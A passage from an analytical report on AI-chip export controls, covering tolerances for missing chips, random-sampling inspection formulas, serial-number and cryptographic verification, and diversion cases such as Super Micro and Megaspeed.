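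Reporting rules can cause some of the differences between records. In one of the guidance's examples, two countries each require companies to report only trade above the OPCW limit. The exporting country declares 1.2 tonnes and the importing country 2.6, because several companies on the exporting side each sold too little to report. A chip registry would have the same problem if it exempted small sales. A distributor could also avoid reporting the sale of 1,000 chips by selling them in batches just below the limit.

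Shared definitions would help but are probably not enough. According to the WTO, the convention's member countries agreed in 2008 on what counts as an "import" in these declarations, partly to reduce discrepancies. More than a decade later, about 70% of the larger transfers still didn't match.

A fixed limit can also close a case without fully explaining it. In another of the guidance's examples, an exporter declares 55 tonnes of a chemical and the importer declares 20. The exporter then finds that 20 of its 55 tonnes were a different chemical. The remaining gap is 15 tonnes, which is below the limit, so the organization no longer counts it as a discrepancy. This is reasonable for an industrial chemical traded in bulk, but 15 missing AI servers would still be worth finding.

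### How many missing chips would matter

A tolerance for AI chips needs something like the significant quantity. This is harder to define than it is for plutonium, because there is no minimum number below which chips are useless. A thousand chips can do roughly twice as much work as 500, so a government has to decide what it wants to prevent.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to approach this when they discuss how a data center could prove that it has not broken a limit on AI training. It would account for most of its chips' working time and then show that the unverified remainder was too small for a violation. The same reasoning gives a tolerance for missing chips:

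*tolerance = chip-days needed for a violation ÷ days before anyone would notice*

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets an upper limit on a training run that 1,700 H100s could reach in about a week. That is roughly 11,900 chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip working for one day. If a secret project could run for a year before anyone noticed, it could reach the same limit with 33 missing chips.

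If training a frontier model takes 100,000 chips for 100 days, or 10 million chip-days, a secret project would need about 27,400 chips to finish in a year. These inputs are illustrative, and the largest training runs in 2026 may need more. The calculation also assumes that a smaller cluster would be just as efficient, which favors the secret project.

The US license rule for data centers that serve Chinese companies suggests a number in between, about 760 H100s. This number shows roughly how much computing power the US government thinks is worth controlling, though BIS didn't choose it as an accounting tolerance.

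These quantities are small compared with the number of chips sold. At $40,000 per chip, Nvidia's data center computing revenue for fiscal 2026 would correspond to about 4 million chips. The table shows how accurate a yearly balance of all 4 million would have to be to detect each loss with 90% probability, allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm:

| Loss to detect | Why it might matter | Standard error needed | Share of 4 million chips |
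|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 33 | Could reach the draft treaty's training limit in a year | 11 | 0.0003% |
| 760 | Equals the limit in the US license rule | 260 | 0.006% |
| 5,000 | Could be one of several sites in a large training run | 1,700 | 0.04% |
| 100,000 | Could be a frontier training cluster | 34,000 | 0.9% |

The IAEA's standards for measurement error at nuclear processing plants range from 0.2% for uranium enrichment to 1% for plutonium reprocessing. A chip balance with similar accuracy could detect the loss of a whole frontier cluster, but to detect 5,000 missing chips it would need to be about five times as accurate as the balance at an enrichment plant. An outsider's estimate with a standard error of 5% would reliably detect only losses of around 585,000 chips or more. Comparing totals alone is therefore a poor way to find losses smaller than a frontier cluster. Counting individual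 chips avoids this measurement error, which is the strongest reason to record serial numbers.

Estimates based on electricity use have a similar weakness. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that no published study measures how often power monitoring misidentifies other computing as AI training, and that regulators would need those error rates before basing decisions on it. Without a standard error for these estimates, regulators cannot set a threshold for unexplained differences.

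The registry proposals above don't set a tolerance for unexplained differences, though they give limits for other purposes, such as the draft treaty's monitoring limit of 16 H100s. The closest figure to a tolerance is the 1% loss in the 2023 calculation for random inspections. For a year's sales of 4 million chips, a 1% loss would be 40,000 chips, more than 50 times the limit in the US license rule.

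Percentage tolerances are generally risky. Even 0.1% would allow 4,000 missing chips a year, and more as sales grew. A fixed limit, like those the OPCW uses, does not grow with sales. Because chips keep getting faster, the limit should be set in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power equal to one H100. If a newer chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, a tolerance of 760 H100-equivalents allows only 304 of them to be missing.

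Splitting the balance into smaller parts makes it more sensitive. With a standard error of 0.5%, a worldwide balance of 4 million chips could reliably detect a loss of about 58,500. A balance for one country that imports 100,000 chips a year, with the same percentage error, could detect a loss of about 1,460. Nuclear inspectors also draw up separate balances for different parts of a plant.

Tolerances for individual companies can add up. If each of 50 distributors can lose 100 chips without an investigation, a smuggler could collect 5,000. Scher and Thiergart expect that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together, so the chips wouldn't have to be in one place. A regulator therefore needs a limit on the combined losses as well as on each company's, and should add up losses over several years because the chips last that long.

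For customs data, the regulator can estimate the standard error from past differences. In the earlier example of two countries' trade figures, 30 servers were still unexplained after the adjustments. If that remainder normally varies with a standard error of 25 servers, the threshold would be 41. A difference of 30 servers would then not cause an alarm, even though it represents 240 chips. Past differences may include diverted servers, which would make the threshold too high. The regulator could reduce this problem by using figures for similar products that nobody has a reason to smuggle.

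For a serial registry, the size of an unexplained difference should affect only how urgently a regulator investigates it. The regulator might write to the owner about one missing module, ask to see the machine if eight are missing from the same server, and inspect immediately if several hundred are missing at one company. It could also count all the missing chips in a country and treat a total of 760 H100-equivalents as urgent, however many owners were involved.

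Any such thresholds would be rough at first. An advisory group recommended the IAEA's original detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines rather than requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. A chip regulator could also start with provisional thresholds and adjust them after a year or two, once it knew how large the differences at honest companies usually were.

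## Checking the records against the hardware itself

A registry can have no unexplained differences from the other records and still be wrong about where the chips are. Companies copy figures from one document to the next, and a front company's records can still match everyone else's after it has sent the chips to China.

A physical count tests whether the chips are in the building on a particular day. An inspector can find missing chips by taking serial numbers from the registry and asking to see those chips, and can find unregistered ones by picking chips in the machine hall and looking them up. American auditors used the second method at the Afghan army's central depot and found unregistered weapons.

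### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors rarely have time to check everything, so they take a random sample. If some chips are missing, the number to check is approximately:

*n ≈ (1 − β^(1/d)) × (N − (d − 1)/2)*

- *n* is the number of chips to check.
- *N* is the number of chips on the list.
- *d* is the number of missing chips that the inspector wants to be able to detect.
- *β* is the chance of overlooking the loss that the inspector will accept. For 95% detection, it is 0.05.

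"Detection" here means drawing at least one of the missing chips. With *n* checks, each missing chip has a probability of 1 − *n*/*N* of not being drawn, so the probability that none of the *d* missing chips is drawn is roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting this equal to *β* and solving for *n* gives (1 − *β*^(1/*d*)) × *N*. The remaining term is a small correction. If one missing chip is not drawn, all the checks fell on the other *N* − 1 chips, so the next missing chip is slightly more likely to be drawn.

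For a list of 10,000 chips with 500 missing, 0.05^(1/500) is about 0.99403. The formula gives 0.00597 × 9,750.5, or 58.2, so 59 checks are enough. With only 10 missing, it gives 0.2589 × 9,995.5, or almost 2,600 checks.

| Missing chips out of 10,000 | Checks for 95% detection | Checks for 99% detection |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 29 | 44 |
| 500 | 59 | 90 |
| 100 | 294 | 448 |
| 50 | 581 | 878 |
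| 10 | 2,588 | 3,689 |
| 1 | 9,500 | 9,900 |

For large lists, the number of checks needed depends mainly on the share of chips missing. If 5% of a million chips were missing, 59 checks would still be enough. Sampling is therefore likely to expose an owner who has sold much of its stock, but unlikely to detect the theft of a few modules.

The number of servers an inspector needs to check also depends on whether chips disappear one at a time or in whole servers. The 10,000 chips would fill 1,250 servers of eight. If someone had removed one chip from each of 500 servers, an inspector who checked every chip in six random servers would have a 95% chance of noticing. If about the same number of chips had left in 63 complete servers, the inspector would need to ask to see 57 random servers to have the same chance.

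A failed check doesn't prove diversion. If 1% of registry entries were wrong for innocent reasons, 59 checks would have a 45% chance of finding at least one such error.

The formula applies only if the sample is random. The inspector therefore has to choose the serial numbers, and the owner shouldn't learn them early enough to borrow those chips from elsewhere. If the owner picks the servers, even a large sample may reveal nothing.

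This calculation also assumes that nobody can fake a serial number. Suppose the owner has replaced each missing chip with a substitute, and the inspector recognizes a substitute only half the time. The number of checks needed to detect that 500 chips are missing then rises from 59 to 117. If the inspector recognizes one substitute in ten, it rises to 583. If the inspector can't recognize them at all, even checking all 10,000 chips won't reveal that any are missing.

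### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and was its senior vice president of business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors describe as a "fixer."

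In the press release *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1," to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled these servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

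Prosecutors say Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Journalists often give this as the value of the diverted technology. The prosecutors allege that the defendants conspired to divert billions of dollars' worth, but the only specific figure they give for servers that reached China is at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

If the allegations are true, Company-1 was much like the front company that Grunewald and Aird had imagined in 2023, and the production, sales and delivery records would all have matched.

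Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an account of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data center space. CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* quotes prosecutors accusing the defendants of exchanging drafts of false answers and pressuring members of the compliance team.

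EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the team saw non-working replicas, and that the real servers had already gone to China. The exact number is somewhat uncertain, because the U.S. Attorney's Office mentions only "thousands" of dummy servers. With eight chips each, 2,107 real servers would have held 16,856 chips. At $270,000 per server, the average for the Dell servers that went from India to Russia, they would have been worth about $570 million, less than a quarter of Company-1's purchases.

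The Commerce Department then arranged its own inspection for December 2025. Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker prepared some of the same dummies in advance, partly by moving labels and serial-number stickers, while surveillance cameras recorded them. EconoTimes dates the recording to December 18, the day before the inspection. Company-1 evidently knew the inspectors were coming. During the visit, Sun allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and made false statements to a Commerce officer. Prosecutors describe an attempt to pass the inspection, but it is unclear whether it fooled the officer.

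Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters story, dates the plea to October 8, 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to November 12, which is hard to reconcile with the October reports unless it refers to a later document. Under the agreement, Sun must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Sentencing is due in September 2027.

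Sun admitted to those four crimes by pleading guilty, but not necessarily to every detail in the indictment. The plea also doesn't establish what Liaw or Chang did. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. The $2.5 billion figure and the description of the August count therefore remain allegations, at least for Liaw and Chang.

Super Micro is not a defendant, as it pointed out in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). It has cut ties with all three men, and its chief executive has said they deceived the company. According to Constantin, the company said in August 2026 that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

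### Four ways to read a serial number

On the prosecutors' account, the August count failed because of how the team identified the servers. If all 2,107 were non-working replicas, trying to turn on any one of them would have revealed the problem. If only half were replicas, a random test of five servers would have had about a 97% chance of including at least one replica. If only a tenth were, testing 29 would have given a 95% chance. The same doubt applies to any count that relies on labels, including Nvidia's count at Megaspeed if its staff checked only the labels.

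An inspector could identify a chip in at least four ways:

| Method | What the inspector needs | Catches a non-working replica? | Catches a working machine that reports a copied number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the label | A bar code scanner | No | No |
| Asking the software | Power and an administrator's login | Yes | Not if the owner controls the software |
| Reading the ECID | Power, a reader and access to the test port | Yes | Usually, if the inspector controls the connection to the chip |
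| Getting a signed response | Power and the chip's public key | Yes | Yes, unless someone has stolen the key or the machine forwards the question |

Checking labels is useful for finding honest mistakes, and one person can check hundreds in a day. But a label is attached only to the case, so it is very weak evidence of what is inside.

A software query at least shows that a computer is running. The owner could still fake the answer, though starting the server from the inspector's own drive would make this harder. Timing the server on a demanding calculation would also help, because a much slower computer can report an H100's serial number but can't match its speed.

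An inspector can read the ECID, the number fixed in the die, with a separate reader instead of trusting the server's operating system. The inspector still has to rule out a device wired between the chip and the reader, and the vendor has to leave the test port working and share its list of ECIDs.

A signed response solves the problem of copied numbers. During manufacture, the vendor gives each chip a secret key that never leaves the chip, and keeps a public key that matches it. An inspection would then work as follows:

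1. The inspector sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip uses its secret key to calculate a response, called a signature.
3. The inspector uses the public key to check that the signature fits the random number.
4. The inspector looks up the public key in the vendor's list to find the chip's serial number.

In a small example of one type of signature, the public key consists of the numbers 33 and 3, and the secret key is 7. The inspector sends the number 4. The chip calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 16. The inspector then calculates 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. This matches the number the inspector sent, so the signature is valid. Anyone could work out the secret key from numbers this small, but real keys are far too large for that. Recording an old response doesn't help a smuggler, because the inspector sends a different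 number each time.

Nvidia's data center chips have had a similar feature since the H100, mainly so that cloud customers can check the machines they rent. For a registry to use it, Nvidia would have to link each chip's key to its board's serial number, which it could do in the factory.

A signature proves that the chip responded, but not that it is in the room. A machine in a Malaysian warehouse could forward the inspector's number to the real chip in China and pass back a valid signature. The simplest defense is to disconnect the machine from all networks during the test. The inspector can also time the response, but must know how long the chip normally takes to calculate a signature. A signal traveling 2,500 kilometers and back takes at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light, while a signal within one building takes a tiny fraction of that.

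The three stronger methods all need power, which is awkward to supply in a warehouse. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, and some newer machines also need liquid cooling. An inspector could scan every label and then power on a small random sample, perhaps at a nearby data center. An owner who says that none of the servers can be turned on should fail the inspection. Inspectors should also ask why a company would leave hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of AI servers in boxes for long, since the servers lose value quickly as newer chips come out.

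BIS's January 2026 policy requires independent testing in the United States before companies can export the chips they are allowed to sell to China, as Morrison Foerster explain in *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. This testing may be a convenient time to take the first reading. The laboratory could record the board serial, ECID and public key of each chip together if it handled every chip, but if it tested only samples, the vendor would have to supply the data for the other chips.

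### How much BIS can inspect

BIS made about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021, covering all the kinds of goods it controls. Morrison Foerster reports that Congress has since approved a 23% increase in BIS's budget for fiscal 2026, with several million dollars set aside for semiconductor enforcement. If the increase started from the 2023 budget of $191 million, it would add about $44 million, for a total of about $235 million. CNAS's proposed registry and inspection program would cost $11 million a year, a quarter of that increase. BIS also has more license terms to enforce, because the November 2026 rule requires licenses for five more countries.

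The sampling formula gives a rough idea of the work involved. Suppose a registry lists 4 million chips, about a year of Nvidia's data center sales at $40,000 per chip:

| Missing chips | Why this number might matter | Random checks for a 90% chance of detection |
|---:|---|---:|
| 100,000 | Could be a frontier training cluster | 91 |
| 5,000 | Could be one of several sites in a large training run | 1,840 |
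| 760 | Equals the limit in the US license rule | 12,100 |
| 33 | Could reach the draft treaty's training limit in a year | 270,000 |

BIS could plausibly manage the first row with its existing staff, and perhaps the second with a larger program. This compares well with a balance of totals, which would need a standard error of only 0.04% to detect a loss of 5,000 chips. The comparison assumes that all 4 million chips are in the registry and that each reading is reliable.

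Travel would be a bigger constraint than the number of chips. If an inspector could check 60 chips on each visit, 12,100 checks would take about 200 visits, a fifth of the number BIS made in 2021. But chips at one site tend to be present or missing together, so 60 checks in one building are less informative than 60 checks in 60 buildings. If there were 500 sites and all 760 missing chips belonged at one of them, 200 random visits would have only a 40% chance of including that site.

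BIS should therefore use the records to choose many of the sites it visits. Obvious candidates include a new company with large orders and no data center, or a distributor with an unusually high number of mismatched serial numbers. BIS should still choose some sites at random, because otherwise a smuggler whose paperwork is in order could expect never to be inspected.

Such visits can expose problems even without a registry. Morrison Foerster mentions ALX Solutions, a California exporter that failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore. In August 2025, prosecutors charged two people with using the company to send AI chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. BIS had other warning signs, including payments from companies not listed as recipients of the goods, so the failed check may not have started the investigation.

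### Serial-number inventories in Ukraine

The US military's experience in Ukraine suggests that regular inventories abroad are possible even during a war. After Ukraine's forces began reporting serial numbers every quarter, the share of specially monitored equipment with overdue inventories fell to 12%. Counting equipment is much easier in a data center, so a cloud company could presumably do at least as well.

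The quarterly reports saved American staff from visiting units near the front, but the staff then had to rely on what the holder reported. The 12% figure measures how many inventories were late, not how many weapons were missing or how many reports were false.

AI chip owners could file the same kind of quarterly report, and BIS could check a random sample of the chips listed in each one. If an owner reported 10,000 chips and 5% of them were missing, asking to see 59 powered on would give BIS a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. BIS would have to wait until it arrived to announce the 59 serial numbers, and take its own readings.

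## Diversion cases that records brought to light

Much of what the public knows about diverted AI chips comes from paperwork rather than inspections. Reporters have found mentions of servers in Chinese loan documents, added up imports in customs data, and asked sellers to explain the results. The strength of the evidence from comparing two records depends mostly on whether both contain the same serial number.

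### The Shanghai rack

In November 2026, Chinese regulators received documents about a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank to the company Shanghai Shuoyao, which had pledged a GB300 NVL72 rack, with its 72 AI chips, as security. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that the documents gave the rack's serial number and that the rack was in a Shanghai data center called the Yangtze River Delta Project. Shipping these chips to China has always required a US license.

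Bloomberg's reporters looked up the serial number in a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte had built the rack, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026). Gigabyte at first declined to name the buyer. Three days after the story appeared, Gigabyte announced that it had matched the serial number to a shipment it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, but it still didn't name the customer (AsiaOne, *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer*, 2026).

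The loan documents place the rack in Shanghai, but Gigabyte's shipping file lists its destination as Malaysia. This is very good evidence of diversion, because the bank and Gigabyte had no reason to coordinate their records, and a serial number invented by the borrower would be very unlikely to match a real GB300 rack.

It doesn't quite prove that the rack is in Shanghai, because a borrower could copy the number of a rack somewhere else and borrow against hardware it doesn't have. The loan is also oddly large. At $40,000 per chip, the rack would be worth $2.9 million, about a fifth of the loan. Shuoyao may have pledged other things too, paid smugglers more than the usual price, or exaggerated the rack's value. An inspector could settle whether the rack is there by reading the numbers of the chips inside.

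How the rack reached China is unknown. Gigabyte says it doesn't know and that the equipment should not have ended up in Shanghai. Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) reports that the company described the rack as a licensed sample, and EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) also mentions the license. The license may have been Taiwanese, since the United States didn't generally require one for Malaysia until November 2026. Either way, the application should name a customer, so investigators could start there. They could also check whether anyone applied for a Malaysian export permit.

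Gigabyte believes it made further small shipments to the same customer after shipping the rack. As of November 30, neither US officials nor Taiwanese prosecutors had contacted the company. Gigabyte had its customers promise in writing not to divert servers, but TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) points out that a seller can't tell from such a promise where a rack goes after it ships.

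When a company called Shanghai Kezhan borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025, it described a server at the site with GB200 chips and listed 32 servers with H200s, which are also restricted. At eight chips each, the H200 servers would hold 256 chips, more than three times as many as the rack. These descriptions come only from the borrower and have not been matched to a seller's files.

### Servers in a Chinese credit registry

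China's central bank runs a registry of equipment that companies have used to secure loans and other financing. A lender can look there to see whether someone else already has a claim on the same machines. Reuters examined dozens of filings, and its story, The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026), gives a total of up to 764 servers and modules worth $270 million. The total seems to combine two groups:

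| Financing | Equipment | Amount |
|---|---|---:|
| Five leases to Century Litong, May–December 2024 | Up to 512 servers | $200 million |
| Ping An Bank's loan to Wuhu Century Longteng, April 2026 | 252 "AI computing modules" | $70 million |

Century Litong rents out servers. Corporate records connect it to the sister and husband of Alice Huang, who founded the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

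An auditor could misread the word "module" here. In Nvidia's servers a module usually holds one chip, but $70 million for 252 modules is about $278,000 each, closer to the price of a whole server. If each of the 764 items holds eight chips, the total is about 6,100 chips.

Reuters says the filings don't establish that the chips were restricted, but one filing comes close. It describes 128 servers with eight graphics processors each, or 1,024 chips, and a combined computing power of "989 PFLOPs." A petaflop (PFLOP) is a thousand trillion calculations per second, so each chip would average about 0.97 petaflops. That nearly matches the H100's rating of 0.989 petaflops for the 16-bit numbers common in AI. Somebody may have multiplied that rating by 1,000 chips instead of 1,024. The weaker H20, which was still legal to export to China at the time, is rated at only about 0.15 petaflops.

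But the H800, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023, has the same 16-bit rating as the H100. A company that had bought H800s legally in summer 2023 could lease or refinance them in 2024, and the filing would look the same. The filings give the date of the financing but not when or how the servers entered China.

The price also doesn't show whether the 128 servers were smuggled. Their declared value was up to $450,000 apiece, far more than the $270,000 average for the Dell servers that went from India to Russia. A smuggler's markup could explain the difference, but H800 servers already in China probably also became more expensive once Nvidia could no longer sell new ones there.

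A separate inventory lists more than 10,000 of Nvidia's ConnectX-7 networking cards at the Shanghai site. Large AI servers often have one such card per chip, so these would be enough for about 1,250 servers, more than twice the number in the leases. The site may have had many more servers than the leases list, although companies also use the cards in storage systems and keep spares. The inventory doesn't identify the chips.

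Nobody has yet matched these filings with a seller's records, so they don't contain a mismatch in the usual sense. Reuters had a similar problem in April 2024. It found that Chinese organizations had obtained restricted chips in servers made by Gigabyte, Dell and Super Micro, but it couldn't establish whether the resellers had acquired the servers before the rules tightened.

A server's model number is stronger evidence of diversion. Tom's Hardware describes invoices from the Chinese company Sharetronic for 276 Super Micro servers and 32 Dell servers, which it sold to a Shenzhen subsidiary in May and June 2025. According to Super Micro's product page, its model supports H100s and H200s. The United States had banned exports of both chips to China before Super Micro first shipped such servers, so they are unlikely to be old legal stock. The Dell servers are weaker evidence because their model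 can also hold H20s, which were legal to export to China until April 2025.

Chinese companies may disclose such hardware because they have little reason to hide it from a lender. Selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal within China, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes. Other financing filings suggest that Moonshot AI, a Chinese AI developer, rents banned Nvidia servers whose owner distributes drones and got them from an online alcohol retailer's subsidiary. Moonshot disputes those filings, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

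### Megaspeed

Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia within three years of its founding in 2023. It installed servers in data centers in the region and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally legal as long as the chips stayed outside China and neither their owner nor its parent company was headquartered there.

In December 2025, Bloomberg compared Megaspeed's imports with what Nvidia's staff had seen on site visits. Customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia showed that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips, according to a passage that Epoch AI quotes. That left at least 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports, that Nvidia had not catalogued.

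Most of the missing chips were probably Blackwells, the generation that includes the B200 and GB300. *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a summary of Bloomberg's report, reports that more than half of the imports were Blackwells, while Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand. If "more than half" refers to the number of chips, these figures conflict, because Megaspeed would have imported at most 68,000 older chips but Nvidia would have seen more than 80,000. The figures fit much better if Blackwells made up more than half of the value. At $45,000 each, 50,000 Blackwells would cost about $2.3 billion, half of the total, and the other 86,000 chips would average about $27,000.

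#### Testing the innocent explanations

Late arrivals could explain about a third of the gap. Malaysian trade records show at least 17,544 GB300 chips arriving in November 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Nvidia was already describing the results of its visits by the middle of that month, so its staff may not have seen these chips. Without them, the gap is about 32,500 chips. Most of the other Blackwells had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg's report.

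Chips still on their way to Malaysia or Indonesia shouldn't affect the combined total, because the customs records count imports. Chips that moved between the two countries could be counted twice, since both would record them. If Megaspeed had imported 10,000 chips into Malaysia and then sent them to its Indonesian subsidiary, the total would be 10,000 too high. The subsidiary imported some hardware from suppliers such as Gigabyte, so not all of its imports came from Malaysia. The country of export on each Indonesian declaration would show how many came from there.

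**Units of count.** A record that counted dies instead of chips would double the number of Blackwell chips, but the prices make this unlikely. The 17,544 chips had a declared value of $787 million, or about $45,000 each, so a rack of 72 would cost $3.2 million. If the records had counted dies, a rack would have cost about $6.5 million, which seems too high. Nvidia's figure was converted from counts of servers and racks, and a mistake in the conversion could change it by thousands.

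The missing chips could all be in warehouses, where Nvidia says it found hardware. Megaspeed also had an innocent reason to stockpile, since the United States had planned to start requiring permits for the region on May 15, 2025, and the company made most of its purchases in the six weeks before that date. Fifty thousand Blackwells in racks of 72 would need roughly 90 megawatts of power, and data centers of that size take time to build. But a company that leaves some $2 billion of chips in boxes for months loses a lot of rental income. Nvidia also declined to say whether the number in the warehouses matched the number missing. An exact count would be feasible, since 50,000 chips would fill about 690 racks or 6,250 eight-chip servers.

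Nvidia may not have visited every data center, since the list it gave Washington differed from Megaspeed's public account. However, two of the eight operators Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. If they were right, Nvidia's count of 86,000 may be too high and the gap larger. But the operators might have known Megaspeed by another name. BIS lists "7Road International" as an alias of two Megaspeed companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

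Storage, perhaps combined with the November batch, seems the most plausible innocent explanation. It is also the easiest to prove, so it is strange that nobody has published the numbers.

#### What Nvidia and Megaspeed say

Nvidia said in mid-November 2025 that the chips its partners had shipped to Megaspeed were "where they are supposed to be." A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Grunewald notes that Jensen Huang has since said Nvidia "counted every one."

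These statements could be sincere even if chips are missing. Unlike other accounts, Stanciuc describes the 50,000 as the amount by which Nvidia understated its partners' chip sales to Megaspeed when it reported them to US officials. If Nvidia's staff were checking against a list of about 86,000 chips, they could have found every chip on it without looking for the other 50,000. An auditor would want to see the list before accepting the result.

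Megaspeed denies smuggling chips and says it follows US export controls. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census would be most convincing if the firm got the expected serial numbers from Nvidia and the server makers, not from Megaspeed, and turned on a random sample of the machines.

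Bloomberg's December 2025 report contained no clear evidence that chips had gone to China, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025). Grunewald, who coauthored the 2023 registry proposal, considers the evidence of smuggling weaker than the evidence that Megaspeed rented chips to Chinese companies.

#### Other mismatches

The November 2025 imports conflict with Nvidia's account that it stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025, apart from parts and replacements that the Commerce Department later allowed. The 17,544 new chips are hard to describe as replacements, but they may have come through another company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* that Megaspeed's records include an $804 million order for GB300s from a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker. The order is within about 2% of the imports' declared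 value, so the two records could easily describe the same goods.

The same records, which Reuters reviewed, show $13.3 billion in Nvidia hardware deals, nearly three times the value of the imports that Bloomberg found. The $8.7 billion difference means that 136,000 may be too low a starting point for a balance of Megaspeed's chips. It doesn't mean that another $8.7 billion of chips has disappeared, because a deal may never lead to a delivery, and customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia wouldn't include deliveries to Thailand.

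At the end of 2023, Megaspeed had only $5.7 million in cash, far too little to pay for $4.6 billion of hardware. Records that Reuters reviewed partly explain this suspicious gap. They include $3.6 billion in deposits from an Alibaba unit, which would cover most of the cost. But the deposits make it less clear who really controlled the chips. US investigators have also been looking into whether Megaspeed is in practice a Chinese company.

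#### The US blacklisting

The US government had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a site the next month, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). On November 23, 2026, BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Anyone sending them goods subject to US export rules now needs a license, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial.

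BIS listed the companies because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. It didn't say that any diversion had taken place, so the listing adds little to the evidence about the 50,000 chips. Investigations in Singapore and the United States were still going on when BIS announced the listing, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026).

### The Keelung indictment

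On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in a case about 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. They allege that 74 of the servers entered China, according to EconoTimes. With eight chips in each server, that would be 592 of the 1,040 chips.

EconoTimes doesn't identify the records that the two numbers came from. The 130 could come from purchase orders or the server maker's shipping records, and the 74 from freight documents or messages between the defendants. A figure as exact as 74 suggests that the prosecutors followed particular servers or shipments instead of estimating the number by dividing a sum of money by a price.

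The prosecutors allege that 74 of the 130 servers reached China, which remains an allegation until a court rules. Officials may have stopped the other 56, or the buyers may have kept them in another country. The prosecutors may also suspect that these servers reached China but lack proof. An estimate that counted all 130 as diverted would overstate the allegation by about three-quarters.

### The Dell servers that Aperia bought

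Aperia Cloud Services, an Nvidia partner in Singapore, bought Dell servers containing H800 chips. Chinese government filings later linked the equipment to Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing, which Alice Huang founded. EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner’s Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026) attributes the story to Bloomberg, which relied on the filings and a person familiar with Aperia's purchase.

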